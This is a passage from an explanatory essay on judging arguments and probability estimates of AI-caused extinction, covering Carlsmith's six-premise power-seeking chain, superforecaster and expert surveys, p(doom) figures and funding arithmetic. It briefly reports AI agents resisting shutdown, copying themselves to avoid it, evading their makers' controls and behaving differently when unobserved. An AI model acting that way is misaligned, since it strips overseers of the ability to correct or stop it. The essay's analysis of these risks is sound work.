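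When a reader suggested testing strange ideas against reality, Alexander replied that this was the difficulty. He argued that people can choose which conflicting studies to trust and how to interpret them on disputed questions, and that few cranks are drawn to questions anyone can easily test. Nobody can test human extinction, but some steps in the argument are testable, such as whether AI agents resist being switched off.

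Experts can help too, if they reached their views separately. Suppose that each specialist's agreement multiplies the odds by 3. Three independent specialists would raise a 1 per cent probability to 21 per cent. If all three had taken their view from the same book, they would count as one and raise it only to 2.9 per cent. Archaeologists almost unanimously reject Velikovsky, so Alexander could defer to them. It is harder to defer to AI researchers, because their estimates of the probability of catastrophe run from near zero to 99 per cent.

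A listener can also ask whether an argument has survived critics who understood it and wanted to refute it. Alexander values the biologists who answer creationists point by point, because he could not have rebutted some of the better creationist arguments without a lot of work. He says historians rarely do the same for pseudohistory, though he welcomes Carl Sagan's critique of Velikovsky as an exception.

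The Forecasting Research Institute tried to organise this kind of confrontation over AI by having people worried about it work with sceptics. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the questions most likely to change the worried group's minds were about alignment, or whether AI systems can be given the goals their makers intend. The questions most likely to change the sceptics' minds were about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities, which often comes up in public arguments, did not seem likely to shift either group much. The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to what the sceptics had asked for than any test score, though they could reasonably want to see an agent pursue more power than its task requires.

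Such exercises are only as good as the arguing in them. A participant in another of the institute's projects, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, complained that in his group "barely any arguing happened".

### Which arguments reach the listener

In a 2023 essay, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere accepts that the risk is important but distrusts very high estimates of it, such as an 80 per cent chance of doom by 2070. One of his reasons is that people seldom hear a random sample of arguments, because of a selection effect in which arguments people discover and pass on. People who find the case for AI risk convincing are more likely to spend years improving it, while those who find it weak usually do something else.

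Even for a careful listener, being convinced is weaker evidence when advocates have tried many versions of their case. Suppose an argument persuades her nine times in ten if its claim is true and one time in ten if it is false. Being convinced by a single argument then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9. But if advocates try 20 versions, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of persuading her of a false claim, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. Being convinced then multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Real versions overlap, so the effect would be smaller, but she still needs to know how many attempts came before the one that persuaded her.

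Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic according to Forethought, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In the report, he acknowledges that he and the friends and colleagues with whom he most discusses the subject are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it. He expects this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct.

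Selection affects reassuring arguments too, since AI companies and their investors have commercial reasons to spread them. Selection is a reason to give less weight to how persuasive the case sounds and how many clever people repeat it. It does not show that the case is wrong, because people also polish and promote arguments for true claims.

### A chain of six premises

In a 2023 email exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, Pinker objected to the form of the reasoning about AI risk. Hanania published part of their correspondence in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. In the passage that Marginal Revolution reprinted, Pinker says that believers start with a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones until they have left experience and plausibility behind. He writes that this "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals" and ignores the countless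 small obstacles that the physical and human world puts in the way of any plan. Neil Chilson (2026) makes a similar charge in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, calling a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic advocates, a "daisy chain of thought experiments".

Carlsmith's report sets out such a chain explicitly, dividing the case into six premises about the years up to 2070 and giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Carlsmith describes their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table gives both sets of probabilities, with the running product after each premise.

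| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or persuasion | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Building a version that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building an unsafe but attractive one | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
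| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounds his result to 5 per cent and warns readers to treat it as tentative. Using low and high values in the calculation, he got answers from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent.

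AI companies now compete to build agents that plan and act on their own, so the second premise looks more probable than it did in 2021, and many people would give the first a higher probability too. Treating both as certain raises Carlsmith's original product to 9.9 per cent. The superforecasters' product would rise only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, because they were already more confident than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They disagree with him about whether people would let a failure become enormous and whether an enormous failure would grow into a permanent loss of control. Faster progress in AI does not settle either question, which is consistent with what the Forecasting Research Institute found.

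Carlsmith changed his mind only slightly after seeing the superforecasters' numbers. He rarely found their written arguments persuasive, was unsure how far to trust forecasters over such long periods, and had already allowed for other thoughtful people being less worried. But he did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view, reasoning that if the superforecasters' agreement would have made him more confident, their disagreement has to make him less so.

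Sempere's essay also argues that each step in a chain of reasoning may rest on an imperfect concept, and the forecasts contain good examples. One reviewer gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness", one of the properties in the first premise, could mean two things. The superforecasters as a group gave Carlsmith's powerful systems an 80 per cent chance of being feasible by 2070, but gave artificial general intelligence only a 40 per cent chance of arriving by then. The definitions differ, though Carlsmith doubts that they differ enough to explain the gap. The final premise is largely a question of ethics. The superforecasters gave it 40 per cent and Carlsmith gave it 95, which more than halves the product of the premises' probabilities without any disagreement about what machines will do. Vague concepts make all these results less reliable, but they can push an estimate up as well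 as down.

### How splitting a claim can mislead

Yudkowsky criticised one way of multiplying probabilities, which he named the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone breaks a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies to a five-stage estimate by pointing out that five steps at 90 per cent each give a combined probability of only 59 per cent, and five at 80 per cent give about a third. Many people are reluctant to call anything 98 per cent likely, so each extra step tends to lower the result even if the claim is no less plausible.

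A second cause is failing to imagine, when estimating each step, that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 95 per cent chance; if it is easy, each has a 25 per cent chance. Before anything happens, each step looks 60 per cent likely, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 4.7 per cent. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step should get about 80 per cent, the third about 90, and the later ones still more. The correct probability of all six steps happening is 37 per cent, nearly eight times as high.

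Carlsmith knew of both problems. He rewrote his argument with three premises, and again as a series of ways things might turn out well, and his estimate stayed near 5 per cent. He admits that this proves little, since he had grown used to his first set of numbers and made the others agree with it. He also notes that fewer premises can hide necessary steps.

The superforecasters provide a somewhat better check, because they also estimated the chance that all six premises are true. They gave 1 per cent, five times the 0.2 per cent in the table. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since the product of the group's median answers need not equal its median overall answer. The difference still matters for funding. If every such catastrophe killed everyone alive, the $1 billion programme would cost $1,250 per expected life saved at 1 per cent, which is less than saving a life with bednets costs,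 and $6,250 at 0.2 per cent, which is more.

Advocates also object that one chain covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound for this reason. For example, an AI might seize power without meeting all of his definitions, or someone might release a dangerous system without a strong incentive to do so. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. The figure also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to do harm, so the total risk from AI should be higher still.

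*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that counting routes can mislead in the other direction. Someone who lists 20 separate routes to extinction and gives each a seemingly small 2 per cent chance arrives at a total of 33 per cent. If the true figure for each were 0.1 per cent, the total would be 2 per cent. Many of the routes would also share the same early steps, so one favourable development could rule out several of them.

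Another argument for low estimates starts from the uncertainty of each step. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the now-defunct charity Future Fund, Alex Bates let the probability of each step vary over several orders of magnitude. His best estimate was about 1.6 per cent, and he concluded that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. However, a donor calculating expected lives saved needs the average risk, not the typical one. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 30 per cent, the average is about 3 per cent, although the typical figure is 0.1 per cent.

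Pinker is right that a chain of doubtful steps is less probable than any one of them. That is a reason to prefer an estimate of 5 per cent to one of 50 per cent, but it can justify an estimate near zero only if some of the steps are very unlikely. The superforecasters thought one step was very unlikely, giving it a probability of 5 per cent, and a sceptic who agrees should say so and defend that judgement rather than just point out that the chain is long.

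### When refusing to listen goes wrong

Refusing to be argued out of beliefs protects any belief the listener already holds. If essays warning of doom should hardly move someone who cannot judge them, neither should Pinker's essays against it. Alexander himself remarks that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. Similarly, someone who grew up among AI researchers who expect catastrophe could use his rule to ignore every reassurance.

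The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further, arguing that a person can know an argument is misleading without being able to say what is wrong with it, just as people know that things move even if they cannot fault a proof that motion is impossible. The less a listener understands the methods behind an argument, the less surprising it is that they find no flaw in it, and the less that should count in its favour. On this view, an amateur may be better placed than an expert to dismiss the argument.

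A reviewer of Fantl's book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* objects that an amateur who is easily taken in by arguments against a belief may have been taken in just as easily by the arguments for it. The reviewer imagines an expert and a novice who know the same thing and then meet the same apparently flawless argument against it. The expert is surprised and loses her knowledge, while the novice, on Fantl's account, keeps his even after seeing her lose hers. The reviewer thinks this cannot be right, and that people can safely ignore clever arguments about logic or climate only because they have reason to think that most specialists reject them.

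Fantl also permits people to stop listening only to arguments against what they know. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction can seldom claim to know that it won't. Alexander's reasoning is safer for them to rely on, because it lets them keep a low probability without treating it as zero.

Even so, a person who ignores every argument cannot learn of a new danger until it does visible damage. The reviewer calls this habit "ostrich epistemology". Anyone who refused on principle to believe unfamiliar arguments would have ignored the chemists' warning about the ozone layer for eleven years, until scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

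Alexander accepts that somebody has to take strange ideas seriously. He thinks people who never learn to doubt arguments they cannot refute are more likely to become terrorists or believe in homeopathy, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Everyone else can wait for their findings to be vetted, just as doctors ignore exciting new studies until specialist bodies have reviewed the evidence. No such body has reached a verdict on AI risk that both sides accept.

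One reader of his original essay thought he was giving up too soon. She had been unsure about advanced AI, so she read papers and textbooks, questioned friends in the field, and formed a view she trusted well enough. She recommended looking at one scholarly paper before dismissing an interesting claim, and counting the separate assumptions the claim needs. Another reader replied that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax.

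### Is Alexander consistent?

In *The Extinction Tournament*, his account of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Alexander recalls estimating a 33 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction. By his figures, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at about 1 per cent, and the specialists put it at about 6 per cent. He also helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed and persuasive story of the kind his essay teaches people to resist.

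In the reposted version of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Alexander confines his own helplessness to "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". He has read and written about AI for many years, so he can say that it is not such a field for him. Believing in AI risk also does not oblige him to accept every clever argument. His essay gives examples of ideas that even the smartest people he knows cannot refute but do not live by, including Bostrom's argument that the world may be a computer simulation. AI risk is not among these examples.

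His position is therefore consistent, but it depends on his own judgement of how well he understands the subject, and people who are wrong often feel that they understand. The best outside evidence in his favour is that he foresaw the progress of language models better than Pinker did, though that is weaker evidence about whether AI will turn on people. Most of his readers don't have even that record to support their own judgement, and in his essay he advises 99 per cent of people, 99 per cent of the time, not to follow an argument wherever it leads. If they take his advice, his writing about AI should persuade them far less than the arguments in it have persuaded him.

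## Can anyone give a probability for an event that has never happened?

Someone who takes Alexander's advice and distrusts their own reaction to the arguments may want a number from people who know more. A person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster is called their p(doom). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put his at more than 10 per cent within a decade, which led to headlines such as the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50 per cent with no date attached, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology.

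In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on any such figure. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because they think the newer estimates are no more rigorous than the old. They point out that a probability has no authority of its own. If they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence.

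### Where a probability can come from

Most estimates of risk rest on past frequencies. An insurer works out a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and a different choice of records might change the answer by 20 per cent. Political events are harder to estimate. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, noted that people could still compare a Greek exit with other failed negotiations or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction by AI far more unusual than anything Tetlock had in mind. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control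 of it.

A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, yet scientists can estimate the risk of one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear weapons tests also help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether the system would escape control.

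Without records or a theory, a forecaster can only point to earlier successes as a reason for trust. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections would not make anyone trust the same person's predictions about aliens. They also make a statistical objection, using two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, they would need something like 100 million questions before anyone could reliably tell from their scores who was better.

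The task is easier than that number suggests, because a tester can choose the questions. Suppose both forecasters answer the same 1,000 independent questions, all about events with true probabilities between 0 and 1 per cent. About five of the events will happen, while the second forecaster's answers imply ten, and the better forecaster will score higher more than nine times in ten. Such a test would identify people who habitually overestimate small risks. It would not answer the objection about aliens, because it would not show that skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures carries over to AI.

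Scoring can also push estimates upwards. Under one common rule, a forecaster who gives no chance to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, whereas overstating a tiny risk brings almost no penalty. Someone who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 per cent therefore does best to report the average, which is well above the middle of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a source of inflation, but it is hardly a fault for funders, because they need the average anyway.

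### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection. Unlike a tipster at the Kentucky Derby, a government that limits people's freedom has to give reasons, and in a liberal democracy those reasons cannot be controversial beliefs that reasonable people may reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. An official who relied on a forecaster's unexplained 10 per cent could not justify the ban to the companies and researchers it would burden. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies or private donors using such forecasts.

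This is a good objection to a ban based on a survey average. It is weaker when a policy's supporters can explain the argument behind the number, because citizens can examine evidence that AI agents evade their makers' controls even if nobody can turn that evidence into a probability.

The two authors prefer policies that would help whatever the risk turns out to be, but they also forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle only settles who has to argue first, and it doesn't show that waiting for the proof is safe.

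### Forecasts that time cannot test

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) recalls that Tetlock held vague experts to account by having them define an event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting to see whether it happened. Harford notes that waiting is less satisfactory when the event is everyone's death. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, goes further in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* (2026), calling the percentages "absolutely unscientific".

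The complaint behind both remarks is that no observation could prove a claim of doom false. This is nearly true when the claim is a probability. If humanity survives to September 2036, that will not prove Hubinger wrong, because he gave survival a chance of almost 90 per cent. It would raise the odds that a sceptic who had said 0.1 per cent was right, rather than Hubinger, by only 11 per cent. If the risk were a steady 10 per cent per decade, humanity would have to survive for 290 years before the chance of lasting that long fell below 5 per cent.

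A sceptic's 0.1 per cent is just as hard to refute, however, and so is an astronomer's estimate for asteroids. The reasons behind an estimate are easier to test than the number. For example, an advocate who expects dangerous AI systems to misbehave can specify in advance how agents will act when they believe nobody is watching, and experiments can contradict that prediction. But the advocate predicts nothing if good behaviour would also count as a sign that the systems are hiding something.

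Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *Prophecy* (2026), argues that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The Irish Times quotes her comparison of nine expert forecasters, who in 2023 gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, with a group that put extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. Disagreement explains only part of that gap, because the two groups were estimating different outcomes, with deadlines a century apart. Véliz also thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, a judgement that requires some knowledge of the risk.

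She argues that people make the future rather than discover it, and her main worry is that a frightened public may give more power to companies that promise safety. This is a reason to ask who gains from a forecast, but a self-serving forecast can still be right.

Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figures may have been perfect, but the planners never seriously asked whether the power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a p(doom) of 5 per cent does not show what would go wrong or who could stop it.

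### What the main estimates measure

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing different outcomes. In a tournament that lasted several months in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists for separate forecasts of extinction and of the death of a tenth of humanity. Because nobody could check the answers until 2100, it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

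The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts. It also publishes automated forecasts, which it introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Each is the median of forecasts from four leading AI models. The models search the web and produce new forecasts every week, according to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

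Other researchers have polled specialists in one-off studies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, and the experts saw one another's reasons between rounds. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Hanania gives the results of another from December 2024.

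| Who answered, and when | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | | | |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% (middle half of answers: 0.25% to 12%) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (top quarter: 1% or more) |
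| **Extinction or loss of power** | | | |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | None given | 10% (middle half: 1% to 25%) |
| **Mass death** | | | |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Death of at least 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Institute's expert panel, May–June 2026 | Death of more than 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
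| Four AI models, 10 September 2026 | Death of at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| **Lesser catastrophe** | | | |
| 272 experts in the MIT study, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or damage to civilisation such as the collapse of democracy | 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks; 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities |
| Institute's expert panel, May–June 2026 | One event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

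The group figures are medians, except those from the MIT study, which are averages.

The MIT study produced the most alarming headlines but has one of the lowest thresholds. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the study's 21.5 per cent as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". An expert could instead have had in mind a financial loss of $100 billion, which is not extraordinary. Americans reported almost $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025 alone, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Saeri and colleagues caution that the study's percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

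Deadlines also change when forecasts are repeated. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, which ends in 2036. The Irish Times joked about spending one's pension because of a more than 10 per cent chance that everyone will be dead by 2030, which is a far more extreme claim.

Even after these corrections, a large gap remains. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, while the expert panel puts the chance of a much milder disaster by 2050 at 2 per cent. In the tournament, superforecasters thought fewer than one in five AI catastrophes that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everybody. Applying that share to the expert panel's 5 per cent would put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 0.9 per cent, though the panel's members might not accept that share.

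One AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test in July 2026, but that test consists of ordinary questions whose answers soon become known. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent, with nine in ten models between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the human researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. If so, their agreement adds little to the human estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that later human forecasters would likewise move towards published medians.

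The public's answers are even less stable. In research connected with the tournament, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the question's wording changed.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tested whether long discussion would bring the two sides closer together, in the same study that looked for questions likely to change each side's mind. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute) describes how the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended the worried group, as did others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. For eight weeks, participants read background papers, made forecasts, and argued online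 and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

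Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why the gap stayed so wide. Different expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. One of the most informative questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

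The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, slightly more than the worried group did. "Powerful" meant better than people at the mental work in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. The groups differed over what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Participants also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

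When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the median estimates were 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the worried. Timing therefore probably explains much of the dispute, but the question changed the outcomes as well as the period, so nobody can tell how much.

The participants also started from different assumptions about the world. Sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, while worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. A few weeks of discussion are unlikely to change such general assumptions, and the result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that forecasts mostly reflect people's existing beliefs. The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either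 view is.

The sceptics took the risk seriously even when their estimates were low. One called a 1 per cent risk high. Another said a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25 per cent chance.

### Deciding without a number

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defends the use of numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that officials who debate AI already rely on forecasts, because they assume the risk is big enough to matter, but seldom say how big. Donors make implicit forecasts too. The $1 billion programme from the first section, which removes a hundredth of the risk, costs as much per expected life saved as bednets if the risk is about 0.31 per cent. A donor who counts only living people and chooses bednets acts as if the risk is lower than that, or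 the programme does less than its backers claim.

This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks declining to estimate is neutral, but it does not show that stating the number improves the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Most people who accepted that figure would consider it an emergency.

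Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who has predicted AI progress well. Smaller disasters offer another check, as Harford also points out. The institute's automated forecasts cover harms such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Its expert panel gave a 62 per cent chance of a much smaller event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 15 per cent chance by 2031, so the panel's forecast can first be tested in a few years.

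The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why such tests have limits. Analysts can plot deaths from past terrorist attacks and extend the trend to larger attacks, though even this becomes unreliable at the scale of extinction. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe present systems, while the worry is about future ones. Correctly predicting how many people will die in AI accidents doesn't show any particular skill at predicting whether a superintelligence would seize power.

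### Forecasters have underestimated AI

The available forecasting record also gives sceptics a reason for discomfort. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up found the superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to AI test results that then occurred. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and automated forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a $1 million prize, by the end of the year. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September. Alexander acknowledges that some experts see no general failure in these forecasts.

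In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), 53 per cent of the experts who answered both surveys now thought AI would most likely be the technology of the century, up from 38 per cent in the first.

The expert panel's estimates of the danger depend on how fast AI progresses. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance that it kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent. If by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10 per cent. The panel's overall estimate was 5 per cent, so an expert who became certain of rapid progress would roughly double it. Differences over the speed of progress therefore account for very little of a hundredfold disagreement.

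### What a funder can conclude from a hundredfold gap

A low forecast may already assume that people will spend money on the problem. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone expects a successful mission to deflect it, the probability of disaster is close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be absurd. The worried participants who became calmer because policymakers were paying attention were also counting on a response. A funder needs to know how high the risk would be without the money, and most of the published estimates do not give that figure.

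The table applies the final estimates of the two groups in the debate to a $1 billion programme, as if the groups had answered the funder's question and every catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people.

| Share of the risk that the programme removes | Cost per expected life if the risk is 20% | Cost per expected life if the risk is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | $6 | $1,040 |
| One hundredth | $63 | $10,400 |
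| One thousandth | $625 | $104,000 |
| One ten-thousandth | $6,250 | $1,040,000 |

Measured against bednets that save a life for $4,000, a programme is worth funding on both groups' estimates if it removes more than about 1/38 of the risk, and on neither if it removes less than 1/6,400. The dispute about p(doom) affects the decision only for programmes between those limits. Greaves and MacAskill's guess of 1/100 falls in that range, but it is no better supported than the p(doom) estimates, so a funder might learn more from studying the programme than from commissioning another survey.

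Between the limits, the funder has to combine the two estimates, and the result depends on the method. With a simple average, giving the worried group a weight of 1 per cent yields a risk of 0.32 per cent. At that level, a programme that removes one hundredth of the risk would match bednets. With a geometric average, which multiplies the estimates instead of adding them, the worried group would need a weight of about 19 per cent for the programme to match bednets. Bates, whose essay warns that "means are misleading" when estimates differ this much, leaned towards geometric averages but accepted in the discussion that there was a reasonable case for simple ones.

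Simple averaging suits a funder who believes that one group is right and the other wrong. If the funder sees both groups' estimates as rough measurements of the same quantity, geometric averaging is more suitable. The participants' different pictures of the world favour simple averaging, but it gives the most influence to whoever names the highest number. If one person were certain of doom, a funder who thought that person had only a one in 300 chance of being right could still find the programme justified.

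## Why do enormous stakes make some people more suspicious?

Some people distrust arguments based on enormous stakes because the number of lives at stake, unlike the probability of extinction, has no upper limit. An advocate who loses an argument about probability can still defend the same conclusion by assuming a larger future population.

Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells it as a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician who argued that belief in God is a good bet. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will do so at perhaps one in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, and Pascal sensibly replies that the larger promise is much harder to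 believe.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for it. The expected gain is 100 happy days, far more than the wallet is worth to Pascal, so he hands it over.

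Pascal states a probability before he knows how much the mugger will promise, so the mugger can choose a reward large enough to outweigh the low probability. Pascal also values every extra happy day as much as the one before, does not mind risk and does not discount the future. All the quantities are finite, so he cannot blame the result on the paradoxes of infinity that trouble his argument about God.

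In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, and justifies the request with research on existential risk rather than a claim to magic powers. Say the pint costs $5, which would save about 1/800 of a life if spent on bednets. If 10 trillion people could live in the future, buying the pint saves more lives in expectation as long as its chance of preventing extinction is greater than one in 8 quadrillion. Anyone with a story about how the pint might matter can therefore make it look better than bednets, and a rival can make a stronger case by imagining a bigger future.

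### Fanaticism and the cost of refusing it

Decision theorists call a rule for making choices fanatical if it favours a gamble over any sure benefit whenever the prize is large enough, however small the chance of winning, as long as that chance is above zero. Anyone who maximises the expected number of lives saved, with no limit on how many lives can count, is fanatical in this technical sense.

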